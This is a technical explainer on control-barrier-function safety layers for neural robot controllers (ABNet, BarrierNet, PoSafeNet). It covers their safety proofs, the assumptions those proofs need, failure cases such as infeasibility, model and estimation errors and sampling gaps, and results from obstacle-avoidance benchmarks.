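### Why the heads must share the lower-order terms

The proof sums inequalities that all contain the same ψ. For constraints of relative degree 2, ψ depends on the gain k₁, so all heads must use the same k₁. Only the last gain may differ between heads.

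Two heads that brake for a wall show what happens otherwise. One head has both its gains at 1, the other has both at 3, and each would keep the vehicle safe on its own:

u₁ ≥ −2v − p

u₂ ≥ −6v − 9p

With equal weights, the average only has to satisfy

u ≥ −4v − 5p

A high-order CBF with gains k₁ and k₂ has the form u ≥ −(k₁ + k₂)v − k₁k₂p, so the two gains would need a sum of 4 and a product of 5. No such real numbers exist, because two numbers with a sum of 4 have a product of at most 4. The averaged inequality is therefore not a valid barrier condition, and it does not protect the vehicle. Starting 4 metres from the wall at 3 metres per second, with both heads giving their smallest allowed command, the vehicle follows

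p(t) = e^(−2t)(4 cos t + 5 sin t)

and passes through the wall's position after about 2.5 seconds. It does so at only 5 centimetres per second, but if the second head's gains are 5 instead of 3, it hits the wall after 1.2 seconds at 32 centimetres per second.

If both heads use k₁ = 1 and their last gains are 1 and 3, the average of their outputs satisfies u ≥ −3v − 2p. This is the condition for gains of 1 and 2, so the vehicle is safe.

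### A head without a solution

The proof uses the commands that the heads' programs return, so every program must have a solution. The most cautious head's program is usually the first to have none. For the vehicle at p = 4 and v = −3 with k₁ = 1, the condition is u ≥ 3 − κᵢ, so a head with κ = 1 has to brake at 2 or more, and a head with κ = 0.2 at 2.8 or more. If the brakes deliver at most 2.5, the second head's program has no solution and the average is undefined, even though the combined command with equal weights would only have to brake at 2.4.

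Adding heads can therefore make a failure more likely. A designer could drop the failed head and rescale the remaining weights to sum to one, since the proof holds for any such weights. But if every head fails at once, ABNet outputs no command. *PoSafeNet* (Wong, Xiao and Rus, 2026) tested ABNet on three obstacles and found that ABNet's quadratic programs remained solvable in only 35% of the runs.

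### A gain that falls

Sharing k₁ gives every head the same ψ₁ at any given moment, but k₁ can still change over time because the network computes it from the observation. Like BarrierNet, ABNet treats k₁ as constant within each time step. The proof requires ψ₁ ≥ 0 at the start of the run and assumes that ψ₁ changes continuously after that. But ψ₁ = v + k₁p jumps if k₁ changes from one time step to the next.

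The jump can make ψ₁ negative. If the vehicle is again 4 metres from the wall, approaching at 3 metres per second, with k₁ = 1 and a last gain of 0.5, then ψ₁ is 1. If the next camera image lowers k₁ to 0.5, ψ₁ becomes −1, although the vehicle has hardly moved. The required braking also drops from 2.5 to 2 metres per second squared, even though a lower gain normally means more caution. If k₁ stays at 0.5 and the vehicle brakes no harder than required, its distance from the wall after t seconds is (4 − t)e^(−t/2). It hits the wall after 4 seconds at 14 centimetres per second, despite satisfying the inequality at every step.

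Constraints of relative degree 1, such as the merging car's, aren't affected, because they have no lower-order term.

Parwana and Panagou (2023), in *Rate-Tunable Control Barrier Functions*, treat the gains as part of the system's state. Their controller chooses how fast each gain changes and includes that rate in the barrier condition. At the moment before the drop, the condition becomes

u ≥ 2.5 − 4·dk₁/dt

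With brakes that deliver at most 5, k₁ may fall by no more than 0.625 per second. A drop of 0.5 in a 0.1-second time step would require braking at 22.5. Parwana and Panagou also derive limits on these rates that keep several constraints compatible. A designer can therefore propose any rule for adapting the gains and let the controller adjust it to stay within the limits.

A simpler fix for ABNet is to have the network learn a single value of k₁ and keep it for the whole run. Another is to prevent k₁ from falling below −v/p, which is 0.75 in the example, so that ψ₁ is never negative at the start of a time step.

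### Training the heads together or one by one

Joint training backpropagates the error of the combined command through the weights and every head's program. The loss can also include the errors of the individual heads and of their reference commands.

The alternative is to train each head separately. Xiao and colleagues motivate this by comparing it to how people learn skills safely, one at a time. Separate training also lets a designer add a head without retraining the others. But each head then learns its own k₁, and averaging such heads is unsafe, as in the example of the two heads at the wall.

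To restore the shared terms, the designer freezes the trained heads and gives them all the same lower-order gains, either those of one head or the average over all heads. The designer then sets the weights, either through a short further round of training or by making each weight inversely proportional to its head's test error. With the second method, heads with errors of 0.01 and 0.03 would get weights of 0.75 and 0.25.

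This repair keeps the controller safe but can make it imitate the expert somewhat less closely. For example, a head might train with both gains at 3 and then have to run with k₁ = 1. At p = 4 and v = −3, its limit used to be u ≥ −18, which hardly restricts it, but now it is u ≥ 0. The head may no longer speed up towards the wall, even if the expert did so in that state. Training the weights afterwards can reduce the head's influence but does not change the head itself.

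Two finished ABNets must also share their lower-order terms to be merged safely. The preprint states as a theorem that the merged model is safe, but doesn't mention this condition. If the two models learned those terms separately, they need the same repair before merging.

### From a solver to a formula

In the June 2024 preprint, "ABNet" stood for Attention BarrierNet, and each head called a quadratic-program solver. In the version that Xiao and colleagues presented at ICML in 2025, it stands for Adaptive explicit-Barrier Net, and a closed form replaces the solver. With two constraints, either neither is active, only the first is, only the second is, or both are, and each of these four cases has a simple formula. The closed form gives the same command that a solver would find, so the proof about averages still applies.

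With more than two constraints, the published code uses workarounds. Xiao and colleagues offer an option called "min", which takes the barrier values as a measure of each constraint's importance. If, as the name suggests, it keeps the constraints with the lowest values, it can overlook a more distant obstacle that the robot is approaching faster. Their other suggestion is to merge the constraints into two with the log-sum-exp function, a smooth stand-in for the minimum:

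b = −(1/β) ln(e^(−βb₁) + … + e^(−βbₙ))

This value is never higher than the lowest bⱼ, so keeping it non-negative keeps every bⱼ non-negative. However, the merged constraint is stricter than the separate ones. If three obstacles each have a barrier value of 0.5, the merged value is −0.6 for β = 1, which classifies a safe state as unsafe. For β = 10 it is 0.39, but a high β makes the merged function bend sharply where a different obstacle becomes the nearest.

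### Ranking the constraints

A car may need to brake with at least 3 units of deceleration to avoid an obstacle, while a second rule limits braking to 1 unit to protect it from traffic behind. No command satisfies both rules, so a quadratic program with these constraints has no solution. The usual remedy is to add a slack variable, which allows violations but penalizes them. The resulting command is a compromise that depends on the penalties, and it may violate the more important rule.

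In PoSafeNet, the designer instead gives the constraints a partial order, ranking some pairs and leaving others unranked. For driving, Wong and colleagues rank obstacle avoidance above both lane boundaries, but neither boundary above the other. The layer then applies the projection formula for a single constraint to each constraint in turn, from lowest rank to highest. A later projection can undo an earlier one, so only the last is sure to remain in effect. In the braking example, the car brakes at 3 if the obstacle ranks higher and at 1 if the traffic behind does. The layer always produces a command, unless a constraint's row A is zero. The designer has to include actuator limits among the ranked constraints, because clipping the command afterwards could undo the obstacle's projection.

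The partial order usually permits several sequences. For driving, there are two, because left and right can come in either order before the obstacle. Each head has its own proposed command and one fixed sequence. Three unranked obstacles permit six sequences, and PoSafeNet used six heads in that test. Ten unranked constraints would permit more than 3.6 million, so the designer has to choose a few. The network also learns a gain for each constraint but keeps it fixed while the robot runs, which avoids the jumps that a changing k₁ causes in ABNet.

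### Why the sequence matters

Suppose a robot's command is its velocity (u₁, u₂). A wall ahead requires u₁ ≤ 1, and a cart approaching diagonally from behind requires u₁ + u₂ ≥ 2. The network outputs (2, −1), which violates both constraints.

If the wall ranks higher, the layer handles the cart first. It moves the command to (2.5, −0.5), and the wall's projection then moves it to (1, −0.5). This satisfies the wall's condition, but u₁ + u₂ is 0.5, which violates the cart's. With the opposite ranking, the command moves to (1, −1) and then to (2, 0), which satisfies the cart's condition but violates the wall's. In a driving test, Wong and colleagues deliberately ranked lane keeping above obstacle avoidance, and the car crashed in 59% of the runs, compared with none under the intended ranking.

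The example also shows a weakness of the method. The command (1, 1) satisfies both conditions, and a quadratic program would have found it. Wong and colleagues write that PoSafeNet violates a lower-ranked constraint only when a higher-ranked one makes this necessary, but here it violates the cart's condition unnecessarily. Their formal definition is weaker, requiring only that the violation come from enforcing a higher-ranked constraint. Repeating the two projections would approach (1, 1), halving the remaining distance each time, but PoSafeNet applies each projection only once.

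### Selecting a head or averaging the heads

PoSafeNet can combine its heads by averaging their commands with fixed weights, as ABNet does, or by selecting a single head. It learns which head to select using the Gumbel-softmax method, which adds random noise to each head's score and picks the highest. A smooth approximation of this choice allows training to adjust the scores.

Selecting one head preserves the ranking because a constraint can be overridden only by a later one in the sequence, and later constraints never rank lower. Averaging can fail when constraints are unranked. For example, if neither the wall nor the cart ranks higher, one head may output (1, −0.5) and another (2, 0). Each output satisfies one of the two conditions, but their average, (1.5, −0.25), violates both.

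If the wall does rank higher, every head handles it last, so every head's command satisfies u₁ ≤ 1. The average of the commands then satisfies it too, for the same reason as in ABNet.

For unranked constraints, the theorem in *PoSafeNet* assumes that projecting onto one never violates another. A sufficient condition is that their rows satisfy Aᵢ·Aⱼ ≥ 0, so the two corrections don't oppose each other. The projection onto constraint j adds sAⱼᵀ to the command, with s ≥ 0. This changes Aᵢu by s(Aᵢ·Aⱼ), which is not negative, so constraint i still holds if it held before. If all unranked pairs at the top of the ranking meet this condition, every head satisfies all of these constraints, and so does the average. The wall and the cart don't meet it, because their product is −1.

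Selecting a head also needs this assumption to keep unranked constraints from overriding each other. The head that outputs (1, −0.5) lets the wall's condition override the cart's, although neither ranks higher. Wong and colleagues call selection "always safe" because each head follows a permitted sequence, but that does not prevent such overrides.

The condition can fail in ordinary scenes. In the previous section, a robot at (−2, 0) had to pass between obstacles centred at (0, 0) and (0, 3). At that position, the product of the two rows is 16. At (−0.5, 1.5), just before the narrowest point, the rows are (−1, 3) and (−1, −3), and their product is −8.

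Wong and colleagues say they designed their navigation and manipulation tests to meet the conditions, but that the driving test may not meet them, so its safety results are only empirical. For the navigation test, they also assume that the commands act about equally strongly in every direction. The robot in that test controls its turning rate and acceleration, and a given turning rate pushes it sideways in proportion to its speed, so the assumption is exactly true only at a speed of 1. At other speeds, two corrections that look compatible on the map can oppose each other in the command.

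## What does the safety guarantee assume, and when does it fail?

A safety layer ensures only that any command it returns satisfies the barrier condition, as computed from the designer's model of the robot and the current state estimate. Designers often call such a controller safe "by construction", but this does not by itself guarantee forward invariance, which means that a robot that starts in the safe set stays there. Forward invariance also requires that an allowed command exists at every step, that the model and state estimate are correct, that the condition holds between control steps as well as at them, and that the barrier function describes the real hazard. The solver can report when no allowed command exists, but nothing in the layer checks the other assumptions.

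### Brakes that are too weak

Suppose the vehicle from the earlier examples, 4 metres from the wall and approaching at 3 metres per second, can accelerate or brake at no more than 1.5 metres per second squared. Full braking stops it in v²/(2 × 1.5) = 3 metres, 1 metre short of the wall. But with both gains at 1, the barrier condition requires braking at 2 metres per second squared, so the quadratic program has no solution.

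In this case the failure is harmless if the designer has added a fallback that brakes fully. The required braking then drops below 1.5 after about 0.8 seconds, and the program has a solution again. But the safety proof doesn't cover that interval, because the layer has no output during it.

Higher gains reduce the braking required initially but increase it later. With both gains at 1.5, the vehicle may coast at first, but if it then brakes no harder than it must, the required braking peaks at 1.66 after 0.67 seconds. With both gains at 2, the vehicle may accelerate towards the wall at the full 1.5. If it does so for as long as the condition allows, then brakes only as hard as the condition requires, the program stops having a solution after 0.39 seconds. By then the wall is 2.76 metres away and the vehicle needs 3.29 metres to stop. Even if it brakes fully from then on, it hits the wall at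 1.25 metres per second, although every earlier command satisfied the barrier condition.

No pair of equal gains removes the problem for a vehicle that always uses the smallest allowed command. Gains of about 1.28 come closest, with a peak demand of 1.51.

A different barrier function removes this problem. The vehicle can stop in time exactly when p ≥ v²/(2u_max), where u_max is its strongest braking. With u_max = 1.5, this gives b = p − v²/3. Full braking keeps this b constant, so it satisfies the barrier condition whenever b is non-negative, and the program always has a solution. At the start b is 1, and with a gain of 1 the vehicle must brake at 1 or more, which is within its limit of 1.5. Few robots have such a simple formula. For systems with few state variables, a computer can calculate the set of states from which the robot can still be kept safe, but on a grid the amount of computation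 grows exponentially with the number of variables.

### Candidate barriers and robots that can stand still

In Kim's terms, the distance to the wall is only a candidate CBF here, not a valid one, because weak brakes can make its barrier condition impossible to meet. Kim argues that many robotics papers never check for this. They choose a distance function, cite the CBF theorem and declare the robot safe, which amounts to saying that the robot is safe if a safe controller exists. Kim's extreme example is a vehicle that touches the wall while moving into it at the speed of light, with its acceleration limited to 1. The state still qualifies as safe under the candidate CBF because the distance is zero, but no controller can prevent the crash.

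Experiments often fail to expose the gap because the test robot is passively safe, meaning that it stays in the safe set if its command is zero. A robot that directly controls its velocity is passively safe among fixed obstacles because a zero command makes it stand still. The same is true of a robot arm in the common simplified model where the command sets the speed of each joint. A robot with inertia, such as a double integrator (a point whose command is its acceleration), can keep moving when the command is zero and leave the safe set.

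Kim tested all three in simulation, with 10 randomly placed round obstacles and 100 trials per setting. One controller enforced a barrier condition. The other enforced a naive constraint, which only required the robot to be clear of obstacles at the next time step, or two steps ahead for the double integrator. On the two passively safe systems, neither controller caused a single collision at any setting. The results for the double integrator, as ranges over top speeds from 1 to 5 metres per second, were very different:

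| Constraint | Both gains | Collisions | Runs with no solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | none | 87–93% | 0% |
| High-order CBF | 1 or 2 | 0% | 0% |
| High-order CBF | 3 | 0–33% | 0–6% |
| High-order CBF | 4 | 17–68% | 0–8% |
| High-order CBF | 5 | 50–82% | 1–7% |

The naive constraint fails because it covers only the next 0.02 seconds. At 5 metres per second, the robot travels 0.1 metres in that time but needs 2.5 metres to stop, even at its maximum braking of 5 metres per second squared.

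A solver that never reports an error is therefore poor evidence of safety. The naive program had a solution in every run. In the worst setting for the high-order CBF, 82 of 100 runs ended in a collision and only 2 counted as infeasible, so at least 80 runs hit an obstacle without a recorded solver failure. The runs without collisions don't validate the low gains either, as Kim points out, since 100 successes leave open what happens from other starting states. (In a separate simulation of robots among moving obstacles, Kim's barrier filter reduced collisions but did not eliminate them.)

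Whether a candidate barrier is valid depends on the robot as much as on the gains. In *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure*, Bhave and Khound (2026) started simulated vehicles close to an obstacle and moving towards it, and recorded which starts each barrier classed as safe. For a planar aircraft, a high-order CBF with a first gain of 2 classed 138 starts as safe, and 26 of them ended in a collision. With a first gain of 4, it classed 235 as safe, and 84 ended in a collision. For a double integrator, the same barrier with a first gain of 4 classed 205 starts as safe, and none ended in a collision. The aircraft has to tilt before it can brake sideways, and a barrier based on distance and its rate of change does not account for this.

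### Keeping the program solvable

One response is to add a constraint that keeps the others compatible. *Sufficient Conditions for Feasibility of Optimal Control Problems Using Control Barrier Functions* (2020) derives such a feasibility constraint and enforces it as another CBF. The robot then avoids states where the safety condition would conflict with its actuator limits. But the new constraint can also conflict with those limits or with the safety condition. A designer can add another constraint to prevent that, but there is no bound on how many the robot will need.

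Xiao, Cassandras and Belta (2023), in *Learning Feasibility Constraints for Control Barrier Functions*, learned the constraint from examples. Their simulated robot could turn at no more than 0.2 radians per second and accelerate at no more than 0.5 metres per second squared. They sampled states around an obstacle with a radius of 7 metres, tried to solve the quadratic program at each, and trained a classifier to separate the states with a solution from those without. They added the classifier's boundary to the program as a new high-order CBF, then resampled with this constraint in place, retrained the classifier and repeated the process.

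The share of programs with no solution fell from 6.65% to 0.04% after three rounds. When the robot then drove to eight destinations, for 70 seconds each, every program had a solution. Xiao and colleagues also tested an obstacle made of two overlapping discs, where the robot can get trapped in the corner between them. For this obstacle they checked 60 steps ahead instead of one, and the share of programs with no solution fell from 8.11% to 0.04%.

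The theorem requires a classifier that is right about every state, but the trained classifier reached 96% accuracy on test samples for the single disc. The theorem also assumes that some command satisfies the learned constraint, so the original question of whether the program can be solved arises again for that constraint. The method suits obstacles whose shapes the designer knows in advance, such as standard vehicle types. Xiao, Belta and Cassandras (2026), in *Learning for feasible and safe control with control barrier functions*, pair it with a second method, which leaves the constraints unchanged and searches for gains that keep the program solvable by the widest possible margin.

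In *Topological Feasibility Guarantees for Differentiable Predictive Control*, Wu and Drgoňa (2026) try to avoid using a solver at run time. Differentiable predictive control trains a network by simulating the robot with a known model and sending the gradient of the cost back through the simulation. Wu and Drgoňa add a loss that pushes each simulated run to satisfy a barrier condition with some margin, and argue that a finite number of training runs can then guarantee safety everywhere.

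The argument relies on continuity. Suppose the barrier condition holds with a margin of 0.2 at some state on a training run, and the margin changes by at most 2 per unit of distance. Then the condition also holds at every state within 0.1 of that one. Each state on a training run is therefore surrounded by a small ball of states where the condition holds. The set of safe states that the robot can reach is closed and bounded, so finitely many of these balls can cover it.

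In tests, violations fell as the training data grew. A wheeled robot trained on 1,000 random maps had no violations on 1,000 new ones. An unstable linear system trained from 50 starting states diverged in 3.6% of its test runs, while one trained from 100 had no failures. With 16 training samples, a simulated quadcopter reached its hovering position in all 2,000 test flights.

The theorem is weaker than these results suggest. It assumes that a suitable sequence of commands exists from every safe starting state, which Kim says authors should prove. This holds trivially for the wheeled robot, which controls its speed directly and can stop. Wu and Drgoňa themselves describe the theorem as an existence result, and it could require an enormous number of samples. The quadcopter has 12 state variables, and covering a 12-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 takes at least 750 billion balls of radius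 0.1. With 16 runs, the balls would have to be far larger for the theorem to apply. The proof that violations never increase with more data also has a gap, because it treats the certified balls as fixed, but retraining on a larger dataset changes the network and therefore the balls.

### Wind, slopes and payloads

The layer uses the model to predict the effect of a command, so an error in the model becomes an error in the barrier condition. Suppose the vehicle's brakes are strong enough, but the ground slopes towards the wall and adds 0.5 metres per second squared in that direction. The layer still enforces u ≥ −2v − p, the condition for level ground with gains of 1. If the vehicle always gives the smallest allowed command, it approaches p = −0.5, which is half a metre beyond the face of the wall. With both gains at 2, this distance falls to 0.125 metres, but higher gains require stronger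 brakes.

If the designer knows that the slope never adds more than 0.5, raising the required braking by 0.5 restores the guarantee. On level ground, however, the vehicle then brakes more than it needs to and stops half a metre short of the wall. Robust CBFs work on this principle, but the bound has to cover the worst disturbance the robot will ever meet.

*Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the disturbance during operation. A small network learns the difference between the model's predictions and the robot's actual motion. Because the network can also be wrong, a second routine uses its recent errors to calculate a bound that should cover the next error with a chosen probability, a technique called conformal prediction. The controller tightens the barrier condition by that bound. It computes commands 100 times per second, while the bound updates 10 times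 per second and the network updates twice per second.

In simulation, the barrier function never became negative. The robot stayed an average of 0.36 metres from the surface of a single obstacle while a disturbance alternately pulled it towards the obstacle and pushed it away. A robust CBF was equally safe but kept the robot 1.59 metres away. An older adaptive method, which assumes that the disturbance has a known form, violated the safety constraint 42.5% of the time even after careful tuning.

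In a hardware test, Pan and colleagues flew a 38-gram quadrotor in a figure of eight around two obstacles, in wind of 7.6 metres per second. The barrier function was negative, meaning the safety constraint was violated, for 0.38% to 1.43% of the flight time, depending on how they trained the network. Its lowest value was −0.23, when the quadrotor came about 12 centimetres too close to an obstacle. The older adaptive method violated the constraint 53% of the time. The robust CBF violated it only 0.06% of the time, but kept the quadrotor further from the obstacles.

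The guarantee holds with a chosen probability, which Pan and colleagues set to 60% in simulation and 90% in flight. This probability applies to each prediction, so it gives little assurance about a whole flight. The guarantee also requires known limits on how sharply the disturbance and the trajectory can change. The bound derived from these limits made the simulated robot so cautious that its average distance rose from 0.36 to 2.62 metres. For the flights, they used a tighter bound, which is valid only to the extent that differences between successive noisy measurements reflect the true disturbance.

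### Errors in the state estimate

Noise that affects only the camera image, from which the earlier layers compute the reference command and the gains, leaves the barrier condition correct, apart from the problem with a falling k₁. But if noise affects the state x, the safety layer enforces the wrong inequality. A vehicle that overestimates its distance from the wall by 0.5 metres heads for a point 0.5 metres beyond the wall's face. An error in speed can be worse, since with gains of 1, underestimating the approach speed by 0.3 metres per second puts that point 0.6 metres beyond the wall's face.

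Measurement-robust CBFs tighten the barrier condition to allow for errors in the robot's estimate of its state. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) introduced them for robots that estimate their state with a learned model, and *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) tested them on a Segway with a stereo camera. The added term grows with the size of the command, because a stronger command does more harm when the robot is wrong about where it is. This changes the condition from a linear constraint on the command to a second-order cone constraint, which computers can still solve efficiently but which doesn't fit the quadratic programs and projection formulas of the usual safety layers. If the term grows faster than the benefit of a stronger command, there may be no command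 that satisfies the condition.

*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, August 2026) compared existing ways of handling state estimation error and found that methods that add a safety term at the estimated state tend to allow collisions as the error grows. Methods that look for one command that is safe at every state the robot might be in tend to be too cautious. For example, if the robot can't tell whether it is slightly to the left or to the right of an obstacle's centre, neither steering direction works for both positions.

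Their compromise, the DMR-CBF, splits the barrier condition in two. It takes the worst case for the part that doesn't depend on the command, over the set S of all states consistent with the estimate, but uses the estimated state x̂ for the effect of the command:

min over s in S of [∇b(s)·f(s) + α(b(s))] + ∇b(x̂)·g(x̂)u ≥ 0

In the wall example with gains of 1, ψ₁ takes the place of b. If the position may be off by 0.5 metres and the speed by 0.3 metres per second, the worst case is p = 3.5 and v = −3.3. The required braking rises from 2 to 2 × 3.3 − 3.5 = 3.1. Braking has the same effect on ψ₁ wherever the vehicle is, so this condition is fully safe. But a vehicle that can brake at only 2.5 could meet the original condition and can't meet this one, so correcting for measurement error can break the assumption that a solution exists.

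For a round obstacle, the effect of a steering command depends on the robot's actual position, and the DMR-CBF does not cover the error this introduces when the position estimate is wrong. Once the controller has chosen a command, it can calculate how large this remaining error could be and compare it with the margin left in the barrier inequality. If the margin is large enough, the command is certified safe; otherwise, the robot has no guarantee at that moment.

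Rober and colleagues also trained a network to replace the worst-case calculation. It first imitates the DMR-CBF, then learns from simulated runs to be less cautious where there is room. This version, the NMR-CBF, has no formal guarantee. In simulations of a point robot and a 12-variable quadrotor, both the DMR-CBF and the NMR-CBF prevented collisions. On a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot whose position estimate drifted as it walked, the NMR-CBF got through a field of obstacles where a standard CBF collided with one.

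All of these methods need a bound on the estimation error. The manufacturer of a distance sensor may supply one. But when a network processes camera images, its error can be largest in scenes unlike its training data, where the designer also knows least about that error.

### Between control steps

The theorem assumes that the controller updates its command continuously, but a digital controller holds each command for a fixed interval. A command that satisfies the barrier condition at the start of the interval may violate it before the end. Suppose a robot controls its velocity directly and is 1 metre from a wall, and the barrier condition has a gain of 5 per second. The condition allows the robot to approach at up to 5 metres per second. If it held that speed for 0.3 seconds, it would need 1.5 metres of space, so it would hit the wall.

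The usual remedy is a shorter interval, but how short it must be depends on the gain and on how fast the robot can move. Liu, Xiao and Belta (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control*, build the length of the interval, Δt, into the condition. For a linear gain k, they require at the start of each interval that

dψ/dt ≥ −ψ(1 − e^(−kΔt))/Δt + ½MΔt

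where ψ is again the last function in the chain before the command appears. The first term limits the average rate of fall over the interval, so that ψ ends no lower than it would have under the continuous condition. In the example, it lowers the permitted speed from 5 to 2.59 metres per second, and the robot ends the interval 0.22 metres from the wall. The second term allows for the possibility that ψ falls faster later in the interval than at the start. M is a bound on how quickly the rate dψ/dt can change. It is zero for this robot, whose velocity stays constant during the interval, but not for a vehicle that accelerates.

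Liu and colleagues prove that, with this correction, the state also stays in the safe set between steps. The proof still assumes an exact model, which the designer also needs to calculate M. A cautious value of M can make the condition so strict that it conflicts with other constraints, so they propose a version with an extra variable that relaxes each condition.

None of the controllers in Bhave and Khound's tests had such a correction, and all held each command for 0.05 seconds. When the quadrotor started from rest, at least one barrier value became negative in every set of runs, because the value fell faster within a step than the continuous condition allows. In each set, 1 to 7 of these runs entered the safety zone around an obstacle, by up to 25 centimetres. The zone was 40 centimetres wide, so none reached the obstacle.

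An extra safeguard contributed to that result. Before executing a command, the quadrotor's controller simulated the next step, and in some tests another 26 steps of braking. If any barrier value became negative, the controller switched to a more cautious command. Without this check, 5 of 576 quadrotor runs ended in a collision. Conflicts between constraints, which caused so much trouble for ABNet, were almost absent here. Across 1,152 quadrotor runs with the check, the obstacle constraints were incompatible at only one time step.

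Tests can also miss violations between time steps. Wu and Drgoňa checked their wheeled robot only at time steps 0.4 seconds apart, so a robot that clipped the corner of an obstacle between two steps would have counted as safe.

### Hazards that the barrier leaves out

A barrier function can satisfy every condition and still misrepresent the danger, often because it treats a moving obstacle as fixed. If the wall in the example is really a truck approaching at 1 metre per second, the gap shrinks even when the vehicle stands still, so passive safety is lost. With gains of 1 and the smallest allowed command, the vehicle would match the truck's speed only at a gap of −2 metres, so the truck hits it first. Fixing this requires including the obstacle's motion in the barrier condition, using a measurement of its speed or at least a limit on it. Kim notes that the robot also has to be able to get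 out of the way fast enough.

A learned barrier may fail when its inputs omit information that affects how the vehicle can stop. Bhave and Khound trained one for a planar aircraft using inputs that included its distance from the obstacle, its speed and its tilt relative to the obstacle, but not whether the obstacle was above or below it. This matters because an aircraft rising towards an obstacle can slow down only by cutting its thrust and letting gravity act, while one descending towards an obstacle can use its engine. In 65 trials, the aircraft started below the obstacle and could have avoided a collision by braking alone. It collided in 16 of them with the incomplete barrier, and in 5 with a barrier that also received the direction to the obstacle.

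Designers can use a proposed test before training to check whether the barrier has all the inputs it needs. The barrier's inputs, together with the command, should determine how those inputs will change next. If two situations have the same inputs but those inputs then change differently under the same command, an input is missing. The designer can then add the missing input or train the barrier to assume the worst possible value for it. For this aircraft, that worst case would be the weaker braking in every direction.

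Neither option helps with an obstacle that the robot fails to detect. If the perception system misses a pedestrian, the quadratic program has no constraint for that pedestrian, so the pedestrian doesn't affect the command. A controller with a safety proof can then steer the car into the pedestrian even though the layer is working as designed.

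## How do the two kinds of controller compare on obstacle avoidance?

In simulations where a robot must avoid round obstacles, networks that only imitate an expert often hit them, while networks with a safety layer avoid them as long as the layer can find an allowed command. With one obstacle, every safety layer in the ABNet experiments kept the robot safe in all 100 runs. With three obstacles, BarrierNet and ABNet had problems in more than half of the runs. All this evidence comes from researchers who developed the safety layers, and their layers received information about the obstacles that the imitation networks did not.

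### How the tests work

In the ABNet preprint, Xiao and colleagues train each controller on an expert's commands, then let it drive the simulated robot in 100 test runs. In the tests of the planar robot and the robot arm, they also add uniformly distributed noise to the network's input, at 10% of the input's magnitude.

Three of the nine controllers have no safety constraint. One is a single end-to-end network. Another uses Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a network several times with a different random part switched off each time and averages the outputs. The last is a deep ensemble, which averages the outputs of several networks trained from different random starting weights. Averaging can smooth out random errors, but it doesn't guarantee a safe output.

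The other six controllers all contain barrier conditions. They are DFB, which has fixed gains; a single BarrierNet; three versions of ABNet; and BarrierNet-UP, which combines the commands of several BarrierNets using a statistical method that has no safety proof.

Two measures describe how close the robot came to the obstacle. Let bₖ(t) be the value of the barrier function at time t in run k. Then

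safety margin = the minimum of bₖ(t) over all runs and all times

conservativeness = the average over all runs of each run's minimum of bₖ(t)

If the lowest values in two runs are 9 and −1, the safety margin is the lower of the two, −1, and the conservativeness is their average, 4. So conservativeness can be positive even if one run had a collision. Xiao and colleagues count a lower conservativeness as better if it isn't negative, since a robot that steers far around an obstacle is more cautious than it needs to be. But a good imitator should keep the same distance as the expert, and they don't report the expert's value, so a controller that scores 8 isn't necessarily better than one that scores 12.

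### One round obstacle

The test with one obstacle first appeared in *BarrierNet*. The robot's state consists of its position (x, y), its heading θ and its speed v, and the controller chooses the turning rate u₁ and the acceleration u₂:

dx/dt = v cos θ, dy/dt = v sin θ, dθ/dt = u₁, dv/dt = u₂

The obstacle is round, with an original radius of 6 metres, and the barrier function is the usual one for that shape. Xiao and colleagues trained DFB, BarrierNet and a plain network, and the plain network drove into the obstacle. They then enlarged the obstacle without retraining. DFB and BarrierNet changed course and stayed outside it, while the plain network followed the same path as before.

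The same difference appeared in three dimensions, where the robot controls its acceleration along each axis and the obstacle is a cube with rounded edges. BarrierNet's commands matched the expert's less closely than in two dimensions, but its path, unlike the plain network's, stayed near the expert's and clear of the obstacle.

In the traffic-merging test from the same paper, BarrierNets trained on an expert that drove exactly at the required gap of 1.8 seconds sometimes fell slightly below it. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the time between control steps. When the expert kept a larger gap, all ten trained BarrierNets stayed above the limit. With either expert, some of the plain networks violated the limit.

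The ABNet test uses the same planar equations of motion, with 100 expert trajectories of 137 points each. Xiao and colleagues don't give the obstacle's radius, R, in the preprint, but it was probably 6 metres again. The barrier function can't fall below −R², its value at the obstacle's centre, and the lowest margin in the test was −35.13, just above the limit of −36 for a 6-metre radius. The table uses this radius to convert each safety margin into a distance from the obstacle's edge.

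| Controller | Safety margin | Distance from edge in worst run | Conservativeness | Imitation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single imitation network | −14.1 | 1.3 m inside | −3.0 | 0.007 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | −2.1 | 0.2 m inside | −1.3 | 0.004 |
| Deep ensemble | −35.1 | 5.1 m inside | −3.2 | 0.080 |
| DFB | 36.7 | 2.5 m outside | 47.8 | 0.013 |
| BarrierNet | 5.0 | 0.4 m outside | 8.0 | 0.014 |
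| BarrierNet-UP | 6.0 | 0.5 m outside | 8.6 | 0.008 |
| ABNet, 10 heads trained separately | 5.7 | 0.5 m outside | 6.3 | 0.011 |
| ABNet, 10 heads trained together | 12.6 | 1.0 m outside | 13.9 | 0.008 |
| ABNet, 100 heads trained together | 10.1 | 0.8 m outside | 11.7 | 0.012 |

Collisions were common. Xiao and colleagues don't report how many runs entered the obstacle, but the averages and standard deviations give a minimum. For dropout, the runs' lowest values averaged −1.34, with a standard deviation of 0.82. By Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution, at least 73 of the 100 runs must have entered the obstacle. The minimum is 39 runs for the single network and 36 for the ensemble.

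Dropout had the lowest imitation error and was the least unsafe of the unsafe controllers. But imitation error is a poor guide to safety. DFB and BarrierNet had almost the same error, yet DFB stayed about six times as far from the obstacle's edge when each controller's worst run is compared. The safety layer reduced accuracy only slightly. The jointly trained 10-head ABNet had an error of 0.008, compared with 0.007 for the single imitation network, a difference smaller than the errors' standard deviations of 0.004 to 0.005.

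Adding heads did not steadily increase the margin, which was higher with 10 jointly trained heads than with 100. A single BarrierNet kept the robot safe, so the main benefit of extra heads in this test would be steadier commands. BarrierNet-UP, which has no safety proof, was also safe in every run. A test of this size can't distinguish a guarantee from a low failure rate, since 100 independent runs without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of about 3%.

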